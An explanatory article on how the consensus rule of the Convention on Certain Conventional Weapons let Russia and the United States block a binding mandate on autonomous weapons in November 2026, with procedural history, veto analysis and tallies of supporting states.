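# The consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the failed attempt to start negotiating an autonomous weapons treaty

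## Autonomous weapons and the convention that discusses them

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. In November 2026 the 128 states that have joined it met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. They ended the meeting on 21 November by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most of the states present wanted more, but the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia and the United States objected.

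### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision for each attack. A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives into it, can be one. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *What are LAWS?* notes that either an operator on the ground or the munition's own sensors may locate the target. When the sensors do, the munition is working as an autonomous weapon, because a soldier has chosen the area and launched it, but nobody has chosen which radar or vehicle it will hit, or when.

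The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the mechanism in more detail in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed or radar. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a target such as one type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The paper concludes that the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

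A remotely piloted drone falls outside the ICRC's definition because a person watches the video and decides on each strike. This is true even if the drone flies itself along a route or keeps its aim on a target the crew has chosen, since the definition depends on who or what selects the target and applies the force. Software that only suggests targets also falls outside it. For example, a program might mark objects that look like tanks in drone footage and leave an officer to decide what to do about them. Although the distinction is clear in principle, it could be small in practice, because an officer who approves every suggestion without checking it makes the decision only formally.

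Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. A landmine fires when someone steps on it, with no human decision at that moment, so the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It also counts the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, at least in their automatic modes. Such weapons have existed for decades, and a ban on all of them would cover equipment that armed forces already depend on. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with a supervisor who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries that militaries are relaxing these limits as they put AI into targeting, develop swarms, and build loitering munitions to attack a wider range of targets.

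It is uncertain how much autonomous weapons have been used on the battlefield. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones, but UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, an August 2026 news report, still referred to "unconfirmed reports".

The usual term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. States have never agreed on a definition, so two governments that both favour regulating LAWS may have different weapons in mind.

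### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, regardless of who started them or why. It imposes three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check their targets and take feasible steps to spare civilians. The law also forbids some weapons outright, including any that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be contained.

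The parties to the CCW agreed at their 2021 Review Conference that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to UNODA's official chronology, *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. Review Conferences are held about every five years and can set new work. The open question is how the law's duties apply when the attacker does not choose the target. On the ICRC's reading, the duties fall on people and call for human judgement of the circumstances, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must assess beforehand every strike it could make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That is feasible for a gun on a warship in open sea but much harder in a town. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters in August 2026 that a soldier may surrender or be wounded, and so gain protection from attack, and that civilians may walk into the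 area while the weapon is operating.

Existing law already makes a reckless launch illegal, so one could accept all of this and still think that law sufficient. The case for new rules rests on disagreement about what existing law requires. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) says that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply.

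### How the convention is built

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The convention itself is a framework, with rules for joining, holding meetings and adding new agreements, but hardly any rules about weapons. Those are in separate agreements called protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five protocols, and its membership figures from July 2023 show that more states have joined some than others.

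| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | Parties in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body | 1980 | 119 |
| II | Mines, booby-traps and similar devices | 1980, amended 1996 | 106 (amended version) |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 115 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | 109 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells | 2003 | 97 |

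The numbers differ because each state consents to each protocol separately. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest, according to Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The convention had 126 parties in July 2023, 29 of which had not joined Protocol V. Under the consensus rule, a government can prevent the others from adopting a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons within the CCW, even though the protocol would place no obligation on that government if it declined to join.

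Article 8 of the convention allows any party to propose, at any time, a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite Protocol IV, which banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them.

The CCW's parties last adopted new law 23 years before the November meeting, when they agreed Protocol V on 28 November 2003. Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a guide from a disarmament group that follows these meetings, gives the same date. In 2001 the parties had also amended the convention to cover civil wars. Some press coverage of the November meeting overstated the gap. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian, put it at 30 years. That figure is right only for agreements that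 restrict the use of a particular kind of weapon, the last of which was the amended mines protocol of May 1996. Protocol V mostly concerns clearing up what fighting leaves behind.

### Discussing, negotiating and being bound

Much of the dispute in Geneva is about whether the delegates are there to discuss autonomous weapons or to negotiate. In a discussion, they exchange views and someone writes a report, but no one has committed to agreeing on anything. A negotiation begins with a decision to produce an agreed text, and the delegates then bargain over its wording. It may fail, but a government that accepts a negotiation has conceded that there should be a text.

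States must also decide whether the text would be legally binding. A protocol is a treaty, so a state that joins it takes on legal obligations and breaks international law if it ignores them. Voluntary guidelines express what states think they ought to do, and a government that disregards them faces at most political consequences. The CCW's parties have already adopted something similar for autonomous weapons, a list of 11 guiding principles, in 2019. Diplomats use the word "instrument" for either kind of document, which lets them discuss a text when they cannot agree on which kind it will be.

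Supporters of a treaty wanted the November meeting to start negotiations and commit to a binding result. The parties instead decided to "elaborate" an instrument without specifying its legal force, which satisfied supporters on neither point. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In the CCW, a mandate is the decision that sets what a group of delegates must produce, by when and under which decision rule.

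### From the first talks to the 2026 deadline

The subject came to the CCW from the UN's human rights bodies, after Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. That November, the CCW parties agreed to a modest mandate for talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* describes a French proposal for a three-day informal meeting on "questions related to emerging technologies", which the parties extended to four days. The meeting took place in May 2014, and two more followed, in 2015 and 2016.

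At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced these informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, usually called the expert group. Despite its name, the group is open to every party and its members are government delegates. It first met in 2017. It affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. In 2021 it met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report. The Review Conference that December nevertheless gave it a new mandate, to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The central verb of the 2026 outcome had therefore been in the group's mandate since 2021.

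In 2023, after more than 60 days of meetings by UNODA's count, the group converged on the view that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This adds little to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

In November 2023 the parties went further and told the expert group to formulate, again by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let the work proceed because governments that wanted a treaty could regard the elements as a first draft, while those that did not could regard them as material for guidelines. From 2024 the group developed the elements in a document known as the rolling text, which was to go to the 2026 Review Conference.

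The UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, had also taken up the subject. In December 2023 it asked Secretary-General António Guterres for a report, which he released on 6 August 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Another resolution, in December 2024, set up informal consultations for 2025. The Assembly was careful not to open a rival negotiation to the CCW, and the resolution, which UNODA quotes, placed the consultations "in full complementarity with" the expert group's mandate.

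Guterres had called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" since 2018, and in July 2023 his policy paper *New Agenda for Peace* recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026. He repeated the date that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president. ABC News described 2026 as a deadline for launching negotiations, but the appeal asked states to launch negotiations and *conclude* them by then. The November meeting therefore fell further short of the appeal than the news reports suggest.

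By their second joint appeal, on 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric had in effect given up the original timetable and no longer asked for a finished treaty by the end of the year. They wrote that "this year must mark a turning point" and that negotiations "must begin now", and they named the November conference as the clearest available path to starting them.

### What supporters want the rules to be

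Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's proposal, the most detailed of this kind, would ban weapons whose behaviour the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, which could include systems that keep learning after activation. It would also ban weapons designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of operation, and the setting, where no civilians or civilian objects could be present. A human would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. A loitering munition that targets radars at sea could be legal under these rules, but not if the same airframe carried software for targeting people. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a brief by the main campaigning coalition, also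 calls for a binding mix of prohibitions and regulations, and adds a requirement for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. As UNODA summarises it, Guterres's proposal would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other types. It does not name weapons that target people as a separate class.

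## What the consensus rule is and how it gives each state a veto

Any of these proposals could become a CCW protocol only if no party objected. This veto comes from a practice that states have followed since the conference that wrote the convention. Neither the convention nor the rules of procedure for its Review Conferences state this rule, though the rules of procedure provide no way to take a vote.

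### Where the rule comes from

Article 8 of the CCW, as reprinted in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), covers new protocols and does not contain the word "consensus". Under it, a party sends its proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least 18 do, the Secretary-General must convene one and invite all states, including those outside the CCW. The CCW has 128 parties, so 65 could force a conference to meet even if Russia and the United States opposed it.

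They could not force the conference to produce a protocol. Article 8 says only that it "may agree" on protocols, "which shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". States must therefore adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention in 1980.

Delegates had argued beforehand about how the conference would make decisions. The General Assembly resolution that called the conference set the aim of "the broadest possible agreement" but no decision rule. When delegates met in 1978 to prepare, some wanted the Assembly's own rules, which allow voting, and others wanted consensus on matters of substance, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Conference* (1979). They postponed the decision. In the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* (1978) for the preparatory meetings, the chapter on decision-making consists of the word "Pending", although other rules depend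 on voting, such as one that let a majority overturn a president's ruling.

By May 1979, the rules no longer provided for votes. The United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1979), which the conference adopted that September, have no chapter on decision-making. Motions that the earlier rules had "put to the vote" were now "put to the Conference for decision", with no explanation of how the conference decides. This looks like a compromise between a side that wanted no votes and a side that did not want a written consensus rule. A United Nations summary record from the 1979 session shows that delegates adopted a working group's report "without objection". The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) likewise mentions no vote on the convention and its first three protocols.

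Later conferences also lacked a clear rule for taking decisions. In the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the chapter on decision-making has a single rule, Rule 34, under which the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". This is circular, because Article 8 refers back to how decisions were taken in 1980, and the rules of that time did not specify a method. The draft provides for no votes, even on closing a debate. Conferences also tend to reuse their rules. The agenda in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a record of the preparations for the November 2026 meeting, includes confirming the rules from the 2016 Review Conference.

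Only for the expert group have the parties put consensus in writing, in the mandate that the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces.

The treaty text therefore covers how a conference is called and how a protocol enters into force. A majority can call a conference, and under Article 5 a protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it. The parties adopt protocols by consensus out of habit, so one state can block a protocol that needs the consent of only 20 to take effect. That state need not be a party to the convention, since Article 8 gives every state at such a conference "full participation" in agreeing on a new protocol.

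### The default in treaty law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets rules for how states make treaties, has a different default. Under Article 9, a text generally needs the consent of all the states that drew it up, but at an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless a two-thirds majority chooses another rule. If all 128 CCW parties voted, 86 would be enough. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the number could be lower.

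The supporters could make a respectable but probably weak argument that the CCW's rules don't address the question, so the Vienna default applies. "In the same manner as this Convention" most naturally means without a vote, and a specific clause normally takes precedence over a general default. The Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to consider how a treaty's parties have applied it, and the CCW's parties have done so by consensus since it entered into force in 1983. Moreover, the United States never ratified the Vienna Convention.

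### How a decision passes

A decision usually begins with a draft by the chair, who has asked delegations what they could accept. The chair for the November 2026 meeting was Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador. He released a draft mandate on 23 October and began closed consultations five days later, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), an article in a newsletter on the laws of war.

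Delegations then go through the draft and propose changes. Wording that a delegation has not accepted goes into square brackets. For example, a sentence might read "States [shall] [should] ensure human control", where "shall" would create a duty and "should" only a recommendation. The chair meets separately with the delegations that disagree, tries out a third wording, and eventually issues a text with no brackets. The 2006 draft rules require that delegations normally receive this text in their working languages by the day before they decide, though the president can waive this.

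In the final meeting, the president asks whether the conference can adopt the text. If no delegation asks for the floor, the president says something like "I see no objection, it is so decided" and brings down the gavel. Until the gavel falls, one objection is enough to send the text back to consultations or to block it for good. After the gavel falls, delegations may put their reservations on record.

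States probably exercise most vetoes in private, before the formal decision. A chair who learns that a delegation will object to a sentence can remove it, and the public record then shows general agreement to a weaker text. It is also hard to tell how many states are opposed, because governments with similar doubts can "hide behind" the one that objects aloud, as two UN disarmament officials observe in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026).

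### Why silence and absence do not block

A text is adopted by consensus if no state objects to it, whereas unanimity requires every state to approve it. Ebo and Prizeman cite the definition of consensus in the UN's law of the sea convention, "the absence of any formal objection". A delegation that is undecided or still waiting for instructions from its capital lets a text pass by staying silent.

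An absent delegation cannot block a decision. The 2006 draft rules set the quorum at a majority of the parties taking part. If all 128 took part, 65 could adopt a decision while the other 63 were out of the room and unable to object.

States can also vote unanimously without reaching consensus. At a 2018 UN conference on small arms, two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition, so delegates voted on those paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. Ebo and Prizeman do not count this as strict consensus, because states had objected and voted. In more recent talks on managing ammunition stocks, Russia and Belarus let the outcome pass but "dissociated" themselves from it, meaning they did not consider themselves committed to it. The report then described the outcome as adopted "without a vote" instead of "by consensus".

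Since only a formal objection counts, a state that wants to block a decision has to be present, object publicly, and explain itself to the press and its allies. Every party has the same right to block, but a large military power can bear the resulting isolation more easily than a small state that depends on others for aid or protection.

In principle, a president could declare a decision adopted despite an objection. At the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, North Korea, Iran and Syria objected, and some delegations argued that overwhelming support amounted to consensus. The president ruled that it did not. At the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010, however, the conference's Mexican president declared a decision adopted over Bolivia's objection, and it stood. The CCW's rules might help a president who did the same, because a ruling stands "unless overruled by the Conference",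 and overruling it would require consensus. But a protocol that Russia or the United States regarded as improperly adopted would lose most of what the CCW is supposed to add.

### Why the parties cannot vote to start voting

Rule 51 of the 2006 draft allows the conference to amend its rules by "a decision of the Conference". Rule 52 allows it to suspend them, also by its own decision, with 24 hours' notice. In practice a decision of the conference is one to which nobody objects, so any government can block a proposal to introduce voting. States could not avoid this veto by amending Article 8, because amendments to the convention also pass "in the same manner" as the convention did.

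Conferences also have to confirm their rules before they begin, which gives each party another opportunity to block them. In 2024 the parties held their annual meeting informally after Russia attached conditions on observers to its confirmation of the rules (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Supporters of voting could likewise refuse to confirm any rules that lack a voting clause, but that could stop the meeting from taking place, and they are the ones who need it.

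### The odds with 128 parties

The consensus rule is demanding even when each party is very likely to accept a text. If each of the 128 parties independently has a 99% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 28%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it rises to about 88%. For an even chance of consensus, each party would need about a 99.5% chance of accepting.

Consensus is also less likely with more parties. Only 76 states attended the 1980 session that adopted the convention. If each had the same 99% chance of agreeing, the chance of all 76 agreeing would have been 47%.

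Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 parties would have to accept. If each had a 99% chance of accepting, that would be close to certain. If each had only a 75% chance, at least 86 would still accept about 98% of the time, but the chance of all 128 accepting would be roughly one in ten quadrillion.

Governments do not decide independently. The 27 members of the European Union coordinate their positions, and many small delegations follow a regional group. If the 128 parties acted as ten independent blocs, each 99% likely to accept, the text would pass about 90% of the time. Chairs also rewrite drafts to meet objections, which makes acceptance more likely as the talks go on but weakens the content. And a government that finds itself alone may decide that its objection is not worth maintaining.

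The calculation is also misleading because it spreads a small risk evenly over 128 states, when everyone knew in November 2026 that Russia and the United States were the most likely to refuse. If each had a 10% chance of accepting a binding mandate, independently of the other, the text had at most a 1% chance of adoption, even if the other 126 parties were certain to accept. Winning over ten other hesitant states would therefore have made almost no difference.

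### The pull towards the status quo

The rule also affects what an adopted text contains. In a hypothetical example with five states, the possible outcomes lie on a scale from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a ban on all autonomous weapons). Voluntary guidelines are at 2, binding limits on use at 5, and binding limits with a ban on weapons that target people at 8. Each state has a weakest and a strongest text that it would accept.

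| State | Weakest text it accepts | Strongest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 10 |
| E | 2 | 10 |

Under consensus, only a text at 2 can pass, because A refuses anything stronger and D and E refuse anything weaker. A two-thirds rule would require four of the five states to agree, and they could pass a text as strong as 5. A simple majority of three could pass one as strong as 8. If C came to support a full ban, the consensus result would stay at 2, because the upper limit depends on A, the state closest to the status quo. If A raised its limit to 3, the text could rise to 3 as well.

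D and E have a veto too, but it is less useful to them. Suppose E decides that guidelines are worse than nothing, because governments would use them as an excuse to stop there, and raises its minimum to 3. No text can now satisfy everyone, so the outcome is 0. A can readily accept that, but it is further from what E wants than the guidelines were. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty face the same choice. Løvold reported that Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. If supporters had done so, they would have avoided endorsing a weak mandate, but Russia and the United States would still have had no new rules to comply with.

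The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the general theory in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that could defeat the status quo its "winset". Under consensus, the winset contains only the outcomes that every veto player accepts in place of the status quo. Adding veto players can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and the further apart the players are, the smaller it tends to be. Adding a player whose position lies among those of the existing players does not change the winset. The number of parties, 128, is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to reach agreement, because most of them are redundant as veto players and the few with the most extreme positions determine almost the entire result.

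A text can pass if it is vague enough for A to read it as a 2 on the line and E to read it as a 5. CCW delegates have used the word "instrument" this way for years. The disagreement remains, though, and they face it again when they have to write the details.

### What a veto costs and what it prevents

Whether such a strict rule makes sense depends on what it protects against. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed two drawbacks of any voting rule. The first is the harm that others can do to a person by outvoting them or by acting without restraint. This harm falls as the required share of votes rises, since a group that needs everyone's consent cannot adopt a measure that harms a member against its will. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which increase steeply near unanimity because each of the last members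 to agree can hold out for concessions. The best rule minimizes the two drawbacks combined, so a group should require near-unanimity only where losing a vote would hurt badly.

Losing a vote would harm a state less in the CCW than in most bodies, because the state could decline the new protocol and not be bound by it. This suggests that the threshold for adopting a protocol should be well below consensus. But declining offers incomplete protection. A protocol can stigmatise a weapon even for states outside it, allies who have joined may refuse to take part in operations that use the weapon, and the protocol's rules may eventually become customary law that binds everyone. A government that expects to rely on autonomous weapons therefore has reason to block a protocol rather than just decline it. The people whom unregulated weapons might harm also have a stake in the decision, but they have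 no delegation with a veto.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus point out that a treaty on weapons achieves little without the states that have them. The CCW's preamble says it is desirable for all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States". A government is more willing to negotiate with its rivals when it knows they cannot outvote it. Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with bringing a wide range of states into the CCW, including military powers, and note that states sceptical of new rules have taken part in the talks on autonomous weapons. The membership record supports them, as the United States, Russia and China have joined all five existing protocols.

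Another argument for consensus is that it is fair. Arms control affects national survival, which governments regard as their first responsibility, and most states have no advanced weapons programme. If no state had a veto, this majority could vote to ban equipment that a few others rely on, while giving up nothing themselves. Consensus also protects small states, since it gives them the same formal right to refuse as the largest.

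Finally, defenders of the consensus rule expect states to keep rules they have accepted. The CCW has no enforcement body, so a protocol works only if armies choose to follow it. Ebo and Prizeman make a similar point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose review conferences deal with disarmament by the nuclear powers. If those powers rejected an outcome, it could be impossible to implement even if every other state supported it. Consensus also keeps a text useful for longer, because diplomats treat its wording as "agreed language" that they can reuse in later talks without negotiating it again.

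For autonomous weapons, the strongest of these arguments is the one about participation, but having the military powers take part is valuable only if the talks can produce a result. The CCW has produced no protocol since 2003. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that works under the same rule, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The argument from fairness is somewhat weaker because no party has to join a protocol.

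The evidence on whether states obey rules adopted by consensus is harder to interpret. States may obey because they helped to make the rules, or because they agreed only to what they were going to do anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem about treaties in general in 1996, and it is particularly serious here because consensus tends to filter out rules that would be hard to obey. Ebo and Prizeman also distinguish measures on the possession of nuclear weapons, which need the consent of the states that have them, from norms of humanitarian law, for which more flexible procedures could plausibly win broad support. This distinction favours the critics, since the proposals on autonomous weapons are mostly humanitarian. But the proposals would most affect the armies that are building such weapons, so consent is still needed.

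### From an aspiration to a requirement

Shortly before the November meeting, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argued in the *First Committee Monitor*, a periodical from Reaching Critical Will, that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Issar argued that such a system is open to "strategic exploitation", because anyone who can withhold agreement gains leverage out of proportion to their stake. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes these passages.

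Others had made the same complaint before. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blamed the rule for letting a few countries block progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at the 2021 Review Conference. Acheson's *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (2022) described consensus as "wielded as veto". Governments have also criticized the rule. Mexico told the First Committee in 2024 that consensus was a legitimate aspiration but could no longer be an imperative.

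Issar's claim is partly right historically. The General Assembly asked for the broadest possible agreement, not consensus, and some states expected to vote. But by 1979, before the convention existed, the rules no longer provided for votes, so consensus has been a requirement in practice from the beginning. Governments seem to have changed how they use it. The parties negotiated five protocols under the same arrangement, which suggests that objectors once used the veto mostly to bargain over a text. More recently, it has also stopped meetings from starting. On 12 and 13 November 2026, two annual meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas because Russia would consent only if there were limits on when observers could speak.

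The claim about exploitation is more convincing. A delegation that blocks an agenda risks little, since the question is technical and few outsiders follow it, but it can delay everything else on the programme. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states could require consensus only for substance and settle procedure by a lower threshold. This would remove the lowest-risk form of leverage while still letting states protect their vital interests. Much would depend on whether a negotiating mandate counted as procedure or substance, and its opponents would surely call it substance.

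Other treaties suggest that states can have a voting clause and still decide by consensus. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons allows its members to decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, but they took every decision at their first three meetings by consensus. Those members are fairly like-minded, though. The NPT is a closer parallel to the CCW because it includes the main military powers. The rules of its review conferences permit a two-thirds vote on substance after a 48-hour delay, but the parties have never adopted a decision that way. They let the 2015 and 2022 conferences end without an agreed outcome because most states thought that a result adopted over some states' objections would be politically weak. A voting clause in the CCW might also go unused unless its supporters were prepared to outvote Russia and the United States and accept a protocol that neither would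 join.

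## How many states support a treaty and what each count measures

If the CCW decided by vote, supporters of a treaty would probably win. The margin is harder to estimate because the five counts of supportive states circulating in late 2026 range from 47 to 163. Each count covers a different set of states and a different proposal, and only two concern a legally binding instrument.

Three of the counts come from campaigners. Stop Killer Robots announced one during the November conference, and the other two are in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), an article by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring team. Campaigners have an interest in high numbers, but the article lists the 76 states by name, so anyone can check that figure.

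| States | Who counted, and when | Which states could be counted | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | UN First Committee, 29 October 2026 | The 193 UN members | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |
| 130 | Automated Decision Research, running total | Any state | A binding instrument, in general terms |
| 98 | Stop Killer Robots, November 2026 | Apparently states at the Review Conference | A binding instrument |
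| 76 | Automated Decision Research, 4 September 2026 | Any state that made or joined a statement | Negotiations on "an instrument", based on the expert group's text |
| 47 | Brazil, at the expert group's last session in 2026 | Any state that chose to sign | The same, "within the CCW" |

### The vote on resolution L.37

The largest figure comes from the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, where every UN member has a vote. On 29 October 2026 it adopted draft resolution L.37 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold names the five opponents (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) but not the nine abstainers. China and India were not among the five, so each voted yes, abstained or did not vote.

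The resolution asks the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. This wording does not specify a binding instrument, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could consistently vote yes. Some accounts therefore overstate the vote when they describe it as support for binding rules. At least 33 of the 163 states that voted yes are missing from the longest list of states that favour a binding instrument, which has only 130 names.

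The states that voted yes endorsed negotiating, a step that was in dispute. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that three weeks later Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's final report.

### Whether support has grown since 2023

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The First Committee votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly, which has the same members, votes again on the committee's text, usually in December. The table gives the votes for, the votes against and the abstentions.

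| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the set of elements by the CCW, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | No vote reported by 5 December | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |

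The number of states voting in favour has hardly changed. It was 164 in the First Committee in 2023 and 163 in 2026, and in all four years between 91% and 93% of the states that took part voted yes. Human Rights Watch (2024) correctly called the 166 votes in the General Assembly in December 2024 a record, but the increase came from higher turnout. That day 184 states voted or abstained, compared with 167 a year earlier, and the share in favour fell from 91% to 90%. The total was also five higher than in the committee vote that year. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* identifies the five additional states as Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, whose delegates had most likely missed the committee vote.

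The wording has changed much more. After the report and consultations of the first two years, the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) mentioned negotiations only as a future prospect and noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument without endorsing them. L.37 then asked the CCW to move to negotiations.

Roughly the same number of governments voted for a more demanding text each year, which could be called modest growth in support. It is modest because a hesitant government risked little by voting for L.37, which left the legal force of the instrument open and kept the work in a forum where any opponent could stop it.

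The list of opponents has changed too. India and Mali were among the five states that voted no in the First Committee in 2023, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Neither voted no in 2026. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. Its change of position mattered far more in the CCW than in the vote totals, where losing the United States and gaining Mali cancel out.

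### States that favour a binding instrument

The figure of 130 is a running total of states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since Automated Decision Research began monitoring them. A state can be counted without saying what the instrument should prohibit, or where or when states should negotiate it. Some of the statements may be several years old and come from governments that have since left office.

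The CCW has 128 parties, so at least two of the 130 states, and probably many more, are outside it. *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, notes that Caribbean and Pacific states have shown strong interest in regulating autonomous weapons, although many have not joined the CCW or have no delegation in Geneva.

Halfway through the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published a lower figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 98 have also been described as states that support a binding protocol or are open to negotiating one. That is a weaker claim than the title's, because a government can be open to negotiations and still hope that they end in guidelines. Since the coalition's researchers had already listed 130 supporters, the count of 98 must use a narrower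 test. It could include only the CCW parties among the 130, or only the states that restated their position for the conference.

### States ready to negotiate on the expert group's text

The count of 76 covers states that accepted the expert group's set of elements as a basis for negotiations. This is a more specific commitment than general support for a treaty, because it concerns a particular draft. But the negotiations they endorsed were again about "an instrument", and Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legal one, so not all of them are among the 130.

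The count started with a joint statement that Brazil read for 42 countries in September 2025. By the end of that year, 46 had joined either the statement or a working paper based on it. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* lists the four newcomers as Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria. Another 26 states joined at the expert group's March 2026 session, and four more at its final session from 31 August to 4 September.

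Some of the states added in March may support a treaty less firmly than others. Automated Decision Research counts states that spoke through a group as well as those that spoke for themselves, and one of the March statements came from the African Group. A government with doubts may choose not to object to a regional statement because it does not want to disagree with its neighbours about a subject it rarely deals with.

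At the final session, Brazil read an updated statement on behalf of 47 countries. Four of them were new to the whole list, so at most 43 were among the 46 that had signed by the end of 2025. At least three of those 46 therefore did not sign again. They may only have been slow to reply, but they still count towards the 76.

The expert group also weakened the text after these states endorsed it. Their statements refer to versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, and the group adopted the final version that September. Some of the 76 might not consider that version an adequate basis. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the final report as "significantly watered down" but reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating legally binding rules. If those states are the 76, the claim overstates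 what they signed.

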